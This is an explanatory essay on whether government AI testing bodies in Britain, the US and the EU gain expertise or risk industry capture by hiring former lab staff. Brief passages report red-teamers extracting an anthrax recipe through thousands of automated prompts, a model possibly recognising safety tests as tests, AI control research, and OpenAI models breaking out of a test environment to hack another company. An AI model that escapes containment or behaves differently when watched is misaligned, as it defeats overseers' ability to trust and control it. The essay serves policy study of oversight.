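# Whether hiring AI experts from industry strengthens government or lets industry capture it

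## What is the dispute about, and which bodies does it concern?

Governments that test or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) recruit many of their specialists from the companies that build it, and some officials later go to work for those companies. Supporters see this as the quickest way for a state to understand a technology that a handful of firms control, while critics think it lets those firms shape their own supervision. The dispute dates from 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their first government institutes for testing advanced AI. It has mattered more since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine AI developers.

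The companies involved develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a company is usually called a "lab", and a "lab alumnus" is someone who worked at one before joining government. An "oversight body" is any public body that tests, advises on or regulates these systems, even if it cannot issue orders or fines.

### Capacity, capture and the revolving door

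State capacity is a government's ability to find out what it needs to know and to carry out what it decides. A government can have one of these abilities without the other. It may understand exactly how dangerous a model is but have no legal means of stopping its release, or it may hold every legal power but employ nobody who can tell whether a company's safety report is sound. Recruits from labs can provide the missing knowledge, but they can't give a government new legal powers, which require legislation.

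Regulatory capture occurs when public oversight is steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the firms it supervises. It does not require a bribe. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials can become lenient because they have grown too sympathetic to the problems of the companies they regulate.

Definitions of capture differ on whether agreeing with industry is enough to count. Birhane and colleagues quote Shapiro, a scholar of regulation, who finds capture where agencies "consistently adopt" the policies that regulated firms favour. In a plain-language summary of the same study, they instead describe capture as public bodies coming to act "in the interest of corporations rather than people". Shapiro's definition includes an agency that keeps agreeing with the labs because the labs are right. The second definition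 excludes it, but anyone who alleges capture then has to say what the public interest required. The second is better for AI because labs and the public sometimes want the same thing, such as preventing chatbots from helping someone make anthrax.

The revolving door is the movement of people, in both directions, between an industry and the government bodies that oversee it. Critics worry that researchers who leave a lab for government will bring the lab's view of which risks matter, friendships with former colleagues, and perhaps shares. Their worry about officials who leave for a lab is that they acted in office with that job in mind and will take contacts and inside knowledge with them. Counting the officials who leave for labs therefore tells us little about the effect of hiring researchers from labs.

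Some people may move in both directions between industry and government. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many staff at Britain's testing institute turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty", meaning a temporary posting.

### Three bodies with different powers

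Most of the argument concerns one British, one American and one European body.

| Body | Founded | Legal powers over labs | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | None; labs share their models voluntarily | Tests models before and after release, does research, awards grants, advises ministers and security agencies |
| US testing centre | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | None of its own; it works through voluntary agreements | Evaluates American and foreign models, writes guidelines, helps industry to develop voluntary standards |
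| AI Office of the European Commission | January 2024 | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine their providers | Supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act |

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and took its present name in February 2025. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Much of their work is "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to see whether its safeguards hold. The New York Times watched four of them ask a chatbot for help making anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the company concerned, which then tries to fix the fault.

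The institute cannot require a lab to fix the flaws it finds, or even to let it see the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute depends on the labs' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one peer complained that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the technology "regardless". The peer wanted Parliament to give the institute power to delay a launch. This complaint is about the law, so it would apply however strict the institute's testers were.

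The American body is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name NIST uses in its official description. The centre is far smaller than its British counterpart, with 2026 funding of about $10 million, according to the New York Times.

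NIST describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. Its duties include evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The second duty complicates any charge of capture, because an official who presses a foreign regulator to go easier on an American lab may be following instructions from an elected administration, whatever the official's previous job. In that case, one would have to look for the industry's influence among the people who wrote the instructions.

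It is unclear how voluntary the American arrangement is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finalised in August, but not published, a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, the American government has more leverage over model releases than the written law suggests, and outsiders have no published text against which to judge its use.

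The AI Office is a regulator in the ordinary sense. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does the supervisory work, and the Commission formally decides whether to impose a fine. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so the record of their use is short.

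"Soft enforcement", a common charge against lab alumni, therefore means something different at each body. In Brussels it would mean declining to open an investigation or settling for a small fine. UK AISI and the US testing centre can't impose fines, so being soft would mean setting easy tests, wording findings mildly, or staying silent about a bad result. Outsiders would also find this harder to spot, at least in Britain, where, The New York Times reports, the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

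### Researchers, executives and investors

The two sides often have different people in mind. Those who defend hiring from labs tend to picture a researcher who runs tests, and UK AISI offers several examples. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 to become the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

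Critics more often have in mind people with money or political rank. The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group that tracks officials' corporate ties, objects to President Trump's use of "special government employees", a legal category for temporary officials who may keep their private jobs. It also objects to his appointment of investors and podcasters to a presidential council on science and technology. These people help set policy rather than test whether a model's safeguards can be broken. Findings about them apply poorly to testers, who have less power and usually less money at stake.

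The distinction is not perfectly clear. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, is a technology investor and an early backer of Anthropic. The New York Times reports that he sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Leung held a technical management job while also advising the prime minister.

### The two positions

The argument for hiring from AI labs starts from distrust of the labs. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" and that checking it "is the job of democratic institutions". But to check the work, a government needs people who could have done it. Few people have that skill, and many of them learned it at a lab, since the labs have the models and pay the highest salaries. A government that refuses to hire them must take the companies' word for what their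 systems can do, which makes it more dependent on industry.

Time adds to the pressure, because a government that trained its own specialists from scratch would wait years for them. Leung's stated worry was the "relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" that must respond to it. UK AISI accordingly presents itself as "a startup in the government" that combines public authority with private-sector expertise. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that the aim was "scientific capability inside government to understand these systems as they evolve". Support for the institute has outlasted Sunak's time in office. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes a November 2026 committee hearing in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the institute "a global asset".

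The institute also hires from outside industry. It says that its technical staff come from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and Xander Davies, who leads its red team, chose it over a technology job after studying at Harvard.

On the other side, the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) calls the revolving door "another tool in the AI industry's toolbox", alongside lobbying and campaign spending, for obtaining lax rules and lucrative contracts. Former officials know how decisions get made and who makes them, and may return to high office under the next friendly administration. The group wants a future Democratic government to keep such people out of senior posts, above all in AI policy and procurement, arguing that "it can't be Silicon Valley Democrats setting the terms of AI policy and regulation".

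Its evidence is a list of names, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which counted 98 former senior officials in the AI industry on 3 August 2026 and more than 100 by 12 August. OpenAI had hired 22 of them and Anthropic 14. The rest went to a much wider set of employers, including chipmakers, defence contractors, consultancies, lobby groups and venture capital firms. The tracker does not compare the total with the number of officials who went into other industries. The group names thirteen recruits at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the data company Palantir, and lists none of them as having worked at the US testing centre. The list shows that labs value people with government experience, but it cannot show that any of these people favoured a lab while in office.

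Birhane and colleagues sort corporate influence into 27 mechanisms, including the revolving door, and argue that the public "ought to treat" capture "as an emergency". They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Ten involved the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official held a stake in a company while in public office. They cite Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral, as an example of the revolving door.

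The revolving door accounts for only 10 of the 249 cases in the study, and that share depends on which articles were chosen. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, but in 5% of the 75 that the team sampled from Reuters. Labelling the articles also required judgement. Before they conferred, the two readers of each article had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their study is useful for identifying ways capture could happen, but it does not estimate how often hiring leads to leniency.

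### Compared with what?

Both positions can be true. A recruit from a lab may find a flaw that nobody else in government would have found, and may also share the lab's view of which flaws deserve attention. Sunak traced the origin of UK AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing fast and would have profound implications for government, jobs and national security. That meeting can be described equally well as a government learning something important from the people best placed to know it, or as an industry setting the agenda of its future examiner.

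Even researchers who study capture favour more expertise. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The specialists mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, lopsided regulation or none. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, and the status of industry figures came up in seven. Officials who cannot evaluate a company's claims are easy to lead, and the study's recommended remedies include developing technical expertise in government.

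Whether government should hire lab alumni therefore depends on who would otherwise do the work. They look attractive compared with regulators who have no technical training and would have to rely on what companies chose to tell them. Birhane and colleagues count relying on industry's input at the expense of an agency's own research as a form of capture in itself, so excluding lab alumni does not keep out the labs' influence.

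A body staffed from universities is a more demanding comparison, because academics presumably haven't worked for the labs. But Birhane and colleagues also describe companies that fund university research, sponsor doctorates and pay scholars who publish under an academic affiliation. An academic recruit's ties to industry may be weaker than a former lab employee's, but also harder to see.

The last alternative is to have no oversight body, which leaves the labs to police themselves. Accusations of capture can serve the industry by helping to bring this about. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that phrase for the tactic of alleging capture in order to defeat regulation. An accusation may still be true even if it serves this purpose, but the tactic is a reason to ask whether a critic wants a more independent regulator or none.

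The comparison also differs between bodies. If the AI Office lost every lab alumnus on its staff, the Commission could still demand documents and impose fines, though it might use those powers clumsily. UK AISI has no such powers. Labs give it access voluntarily, and in return they get, among other things, a skilled attack on their own safeguards; as Davies said of the companies, "they actually strengthen their system with us". Without people who can carry out that attack, the institute would have much less to offer them.

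## What can former lab staff add to an oversight body?

The case for hiring lab alumni assumes that people who have built advanced models know useful things that others can't look up. The best place to check this is a pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release. The testers choose which dangers to look for, measure what the model can do, attack its safeguards, and read the developer's argument that the model is safe. Lab experience helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

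### Choosing the threats

An evaluation begins with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to harm. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes the institute's practice in October 2024, gives the example of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The testers work out which abilities an attacker would need from the AI system, how skilled the attacker would be, and what result should cause alarm. If they are worried about beginners, they should use the prompts a beginner would write, perhaps copied from recordings of real beginners.

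Former lab staff have no special advantage in most risk modelling, which often requires secret information about attackers, held by intelligence agencies, or knowledge of pathogens and power grids. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the government testers, not the company, with special expertise in threat modelling. Lab experience is more useful for dangers that have barely appeared, such as a model escaping human control, because testers have few past cases to study and must reason from how developers train and use their models.

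Someone who has tested AI models before will also waste less time on false starts, which matters because testing time is short. In 2024 UK AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the report. A worrying result would add another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability would add several more weeks. However, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers have only rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

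### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model that fails when asked a plain question may succeed with better instructions, software tools, several attempts or more time. Evaluators call the search for its best performance "elicitation". UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

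Unwritten lab knowledge should matter most in the craft of testing. The institute's checklist includes running a pilot study, fixing obvious breakdowns and trying every prompting technique that might help. Staff work out the more intuitive and creative parts, which the checklist calls "evolving norms", among themselves. Someone who has spent years training models has watched many of them fail, and can often tell whether a model lacks an ability or is using its tools incorrectly.

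Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can do difficult hacking tasks, and has decided that a 20% success rate would call for extra safeguards. It assigns the test to a good programmer who has never tested a recent model. The tester allows 2 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads and writes) per attempt, close to the limit UK AISI used in its earlier tests. The model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts. To be careful, the tester doubles the limit and gets about 10 successes, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tester reports that the model is well below the 20% threshold.

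With 50 million tokens, the same model would have succeeded about 30 times. The 20% line is hypothetical, but the 5% and 30% come from an illustration in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 percentage points, and the model crosses the 20% line at around 14 million tokens. The tester stopped at 4 million. A larger budget would have been affordable, since attempts at the 50-million limit cost the institute about $10 each on average.

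Raising the token limit alone might not have been enough. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so UK AISI gave its models a tool that let them keep track of more of their earlier work. Without that tool, a tester might have seen the model lose track of its earlier work and concluded that extra tokens didn't help.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that the error can be large. It estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

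Lab experience is most useful before its lessons are published, and an oversight body no longer needs former lab staff to avoid this particular mistake, because the institute has published the remedy. In another study, UK AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with "no specific technical sophistication" required of the operator. The institute also provides its testing software, Inspect, for free, along with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In June 2026 it added a guide to the surrounding infrastructure, which it said every serious evaluation team had been building from scratch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that new elicitation techniques have gone "surprisingly far" even without privileged access.

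People don't always use a method once it has been published. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models and found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best then available. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% said whether it was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why, and cost or lack of access may explain as much as inexperience. Even so, an oversight body that recruited from universities instead of labs would probably have to teach many of its recruits to elicit models' full capabilities.

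A checklist cannot cover some of the skill involved in testing AI models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that testers can always improve a model's score a little more, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Testers must also watch for the opposite error, a score that is too high because the model cheated. UK AISI staff read the transcripts of its published capability tests to rule this out.

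The claim that former lab staff are better at eliciting a model's capabilities is plausible, but it is inferred from what the work involves. No published experiment seems to have compared testers with and without lab experience on the same model.

### Attacking the safeguards

Many labs protect their models with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. When Anthropic let the British and American bodies attack its classifiers, it gave them fully protected, partly protected and unprotected versions of the model. It also shared descriptions of the safeguards' design, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. Anthropic says these documents let the testers concentrate on promising targets "rather than searching blindly". Anthropic was keen to publicise the partnership, so its account may be favourable, but UK AISI also says it benefited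 from non-public tools and safeguard details from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

A former lab employee would have known some of this already, at least about how such systems usually work. That knowledge is more useful when a company doesn't hand over its design documents. Many security researchers outside the labs also know how to break into such systems.

### Reading the developer's argument

Labs increasingly explain in writing why they think a model is safe enough. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's reviewers agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model. The reviewers objected to its small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer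 as a "no". Any competent social scientist could have found these faults. The reviewers also said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it, and spotting that omission takes more knowledge of the field.

Other weaknesses are harder to judge from outside. In a separate review of Anthropic's case that the same model was unlikely to commit sabotage, METR (2026) warned that the model might have recognised some of the tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. To judge how much this matters, a reviewer needs a sense of how models behave during training as well as in finished products, which most people acquire at labs. METR has some of that background, as its founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he hired her there.

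Outsiders can use published criteria to find some of the gaps in a company's safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies against a fixed list and found that one developer named several elicitation techniques but never showed that its tests matched the effort a real attacker would make. But working out whether more effort would have changed the result takes someone who can do the elicitation.

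### Recruits, access and better questions

Irving joined UK AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024 and left in 2026 to co-found a research organisation. He explained his reasons for joining in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and that market forces pushed well-meaning labs to put speed before caution, so governments had to help them coordinate. He also expected to achieve more in government, where very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed.

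The essay shows him seeing what was missing, but nothing in it suggests that the institute needed facts he had learned at DeepMind. Before he joined, he asked what he would work on if others were already handling evaluations. Someone asked him the same question in return, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. In a later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. He also admits there that he had arrived with "AI lab blinders on".

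Recruitment may be the largest indirect benefit of hiring someone like Irving, whose *Why I joined AISI* ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at the institute. Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the AI Office would struggle to attract scientists without a respected one near the top. They report that the British and American institutes made hiring people with lab experience a key performance indicator, and that the British one recruited people with a combined total of more than 50 years of it within three months. UK AISI's *Third progress report* announced leaders from DeepMind and Oxford alongside 23 new researchers. This fits the theory that good recruits attract others, but the institute's large budget and unusual freedom over pay may also have attracted them. Years of lab experience may also be a poor measure of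 how well recruits test AI systems.

Irving gave his account while recruiting for his employer, and there are few comparable accounts from America or the EU. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the US testing centre, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Reich (2025) discusses his own time at the American institute in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, but he is a political philosopher from Stanford. The nearest equivalent in Europe is a remark by Harry Law, a researcher who once worked at DeepMind but has not worked at the AI Office. He told Transformer that regulators setting technical thresholds need people who know "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment" (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

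Alumni should also be better at negotiating access, because they know what a lab is likely to have. An official who doesn't realise that a company keeps a version of its model without safeguards won't think to ask for it. Von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators who fall behind the technology become unable to ask companies critical questions. The hacking example above suggests some of those questions: how many tokens did the company's own testers allow, had the score stopped rising when they ended the test, and did they test the model that the public will get? Anyone can now ask these, but an alumnus is more likely to notice an evasive answer.

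### How quickly inside knowledge ages

Irving left DeepMind at the end of 2023. When 80,000 Hours asked him in 2026 how the leading labs shape their models' character, he described the approaches of Anthropic and OpenAI in some detail. His knowledge of Anthropic's approach came partly from reading a document the company publishes. He could say least about DeepMind, the lab he had left most recently, saying he had "less state on exactly what they're doing".

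Rules of thumb also go out of date. UK AISI says that until about November 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because models got stuck early. Someone who left a lab in 2024 would have brought the rule that large budgets waste money, which would have been a good rule for about a year. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and it has since reported that two newer models significantly outperformed even that trend.

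Staff who test each new model keep learning, and skill in designing experiments lasts longer than facts about one company's methods. But a government that relies on recruits for current inside knowledge will need a steady supply of new ones, which means short postings and a faster revolving door. Von Knebel argues that borrowed expertise can deepen a regulator's dependence on industry over time unless the regulator turns it into knowledge of its own.

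### Secrets and access

Former lab staff can't use everything they remember. Employment law generally lets people take their skills to a new job but not their former employer's trade secrets, and many former staff have also signed confidentiality agreements. They can use a general understanding of why models fail, but not the details of an unreleased training method. If something they saw at the lab makes them suspect a problem, they may have to ask the company for the relevant document and wait for it to agree.

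Expertise also can't make up for missing information. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it estimated their dangerous chemistry knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists training data, source code and logs among what outside experts may need for high-stakes judgements. The deepest access lets testers examine a model's internal workings directly. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model, one whose developer keeps those workings private.

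Two investigations in 2026 show how much access matters even to skilled testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too few people for the volume of material, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of both labs have since promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Even if their staff know what to ask for, UK AISI and the US testing centre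 still have to ask for access.

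## How could hiring from labs bring industry's view into government?

New colleagues may adopt a former lab employee's assumptions about which dangers matter and whose word to trust, because the recruit knows more than they do. The recruit can bring the industry's view into government this way without being corrupt, or even fond of the former employer. Hope of a future lab job is a separate motive and isn't required.

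### Identity, status and friendship

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the legal scholar James Kwak described how an industry can win regulators over without bribes. According to the economics and business publication ProMarket, he argued that American financial firms had helped convince regulators before the 2008 crisis that deregulation was good for the public. On his account, regulators adopt a view more readily when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle.

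Suppose a former lab researcher now tests models for a government and finds that a new model will explain a dangerous laboratory procedure after 200 attempts. The developer replies that no real attacker would try so often. The tester has spent years among people who reason like this, so the reply sounds like common sense from a fellow engineer. If it comes from a scientist whose papers taught the tester the field, disputing it feels presumptuous, and if it comes from an old friend, a harsh report could end the friendship. The tester writes "low practical risk". That might be the right conclusion, and every step towards it felt to the tester like a technical judgement.

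Industry figures' status can influence officials who have never worked at a lab. Some of the policy specialists interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* thought that officials deferred to AI executives because the executives were famous or seemed to have expertise. One said that industry figures who oppose regulation portray "builders" as people who understand AI too well to fear it. An official who used to work at a lab has worked with builders and may be harder to impress.

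Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several causes and that data on regulators' social lives are scarce. In his *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he recalls that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". For example, a tester who thinks chatbots add little to the risk of bioweapons may have picked up that belief at a lab or reached it by looking at the evidence.

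### What companies choose to tell

Oversight bodies also depend on facts that only the companies have. Officials learn about a new model largely from the documents, demonstrations and answers its developer supplies. The developer can influence their view without lying, by describing the tests that went well, answering awkward questions slowly, or publishing less than it used to. One interviewee in the same study cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models.

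Hiring lab alumni should reduce this dependence, because they know what to ask for. But it can also make officials depend on personal contacts at the labs. For example, an official might need to know whether a lab tested its model with the safeguards switched off. An official with no friends at the lab would have to send a formal request. That would take two weeks, so this official messages a former teammate instead, who says the results were fine. The official has trusted the teammate for years and never asks for the data.

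UK AISI and the US testing centre rely on labs to give them access voluntarily, so their staff also have a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, whether or not they used to work at one.

### Deciding what to test

Agenda-setting affects which questions an oversight body asks, so it can distort the body's work even if every answer is honest. A lab publishes a safety policy that lists the dangers it will test for and the results it would consider alarming. Its researchers work from that list for years. One of them joins a government that needs a testing programme quickly, and proposes the dangers and thresholds they know best. The government then measures, perhaps rigorously, what the labs had already decided to measure. Nobody tests for dangers missing from the list, so the results can't reveal them.

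Several of the specialists had similar worries. One said that companies' own safety policies and their voluntary commitments to the White House had in effect set the agenda for regulation, although Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often beneficial. Another said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know the most. A third feared that a political question in which many groups have a stake would be left to technicians. A government that hires many engineers could come to treat political questions as technical ones even without pressure from industry, because engineers are good at technical questions.

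Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* shows how the work itself can lead an institute to follow companies' choices. Where developers agree on the details of a threat and have already built defences, as with the misuse of AI for biological weapons, UK AISI can concentrate on breaking those defences. Deciding what to test is harder for a threat such as losing control of an AI system, because people disagree about how plausible it is. An institute that did only the easiest work would mostly test what companies had chosen to guard against.

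UK AISI did not limit itself in this way when it began research on AI control, which aims to contain a model that might act against its developers' wishes. No developer had such protections in place at the time, so the institute's staff simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind, though Irving doesn't claim that the institute's research was the reason.

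### Shares and loyalty

Shares create the most obvious conflict of interest. If an official owns $3 million of stock in a lab and a damaging report would lower its value by 1%, publishing the report costs the official $30,000. Most test results would probably move the price much less, but a decision to delay a major launch or open an investigation could move it more. Selling the shares removes the incentive. This is the easiest of the four mechanisms to deal with because a government can ask recruits what they own, whereas it cannot audit their assumptions.

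Recruits may stay loyal to a former employer after they no longer hold its shares, and that loyalty need not extend to the whole industry. Someone who still admires a former employer may be lenient with that company and severe with its rivals. Wei and colleagues count enforcement that favours some firms over others as a possible result of capture. Other people leave labs on bad terms and may be harsh on them as a result. A recruit's CV shows which companies they might be biased about, but often not whether they favour or resent them.

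### How much of this comes through hiring?

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

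Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13. The revolving door came up in six at most, since the study's list of the most-named channels stops at those raised in seven interviews and does not include it. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance. Most did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

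These counts are weak evidence that lab alumni are harmless. The British and American institutes were only a few months old, so there was little hiring to observe. Interviewees who discussed the revolving door mostly talked about congressional staff who had left to lobby for AI companies, rather than lab staff who had joined government. The categories also overlap, because a recruit who brings a lab's list of dangers into government counts as both revolving door and agenda-setting. Some interviewees expected the problem to grow once governments had rules to enforce. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts both had no ties to the industry and would refuse to work for it later.

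A former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. Critics could take this as proof that engineers bring industry's dislike of strict rules with them, while supporters could answer that the engineers recognised rules that would not have worked. Settling the matter would require looking at the proposals that Congress dropped.

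Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports instead. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation and drew up a list of capture mechanisms. They refined the list on the smaller of their two sets of articles. The larger set, from Reuters, covered the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate, or breaking and creatively interpreting existing laws. The revolving door was a small part of the total.

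One of their categories covers governments that adopt industry's framing of an issue and dismiss the alternatives. Their paper also criticises Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for calling for deregulation. She is a career politician who has never worked at a lab. If industry did persuade her, it did not need a former lab employee in government to do so, and a ban on hiring lab alumni would not have prevented it.

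### Is catastrophic risk an industry framing?

Many lab alumni in government work on catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted bioweapons or the loss of human control over AI. Some critics attribute this focus to industry influence. They argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, and makes it seem that only the labs are competent to handle the AI they created. They also argue that a developer can call a model safe once it has passed a test for bioweapons, even if employers use it to reject applicants unfairly.

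Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, makes a version of this case in *AI Safety* (2024). He argues that governments and corporations dominate the enthusiasm for AI safety, and that it may give exploitative AI "a veneer of safety". Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make the charge in the subtitle of their 2025 paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI: How 'AI Safety' is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*, which is cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).

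*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for three reasons AI regulation is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions would affect a regulator of biased hiring software as much as a regulator of bioweapons risk. They explain why a safety regulator might be captured, but they aren't evidence that industry invented the risks it regulates.

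Other critics fear that safety concerns will produce too much regulation. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the "Baptists" in an old theory of regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers quietly supported them because they sold illegal alcohol. On this view, sincere safety advocates supply the arguments for regulation that benefits large companies, perhaps through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

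The available studies give both versions limited support. Only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and the interviewees' main fear was weak regulation. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring arguments that people used to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 of the 100 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. None of the 11 was about the threat of catastrophe, although one of the periods they studied included the British summit on AI safety. The AI industry seems to oppose regulation mostly with the same arguments as other industries.

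Lab alumni may still bring skewed priorities. Their defenders reply that many come from safety teams and worry more about AI than their former employers do. This fits the best-known cases. Paul Christiano, Jade Leung and Irving all worked on safety or governance at their labs, and Irving left partly because he worried that the labs were moving too fast. People who give up a lab salary to test models for a government probably do worry more than the colleagues who stay, but that is a guess from a few careers, since no published survey seems to have compared the two groups.

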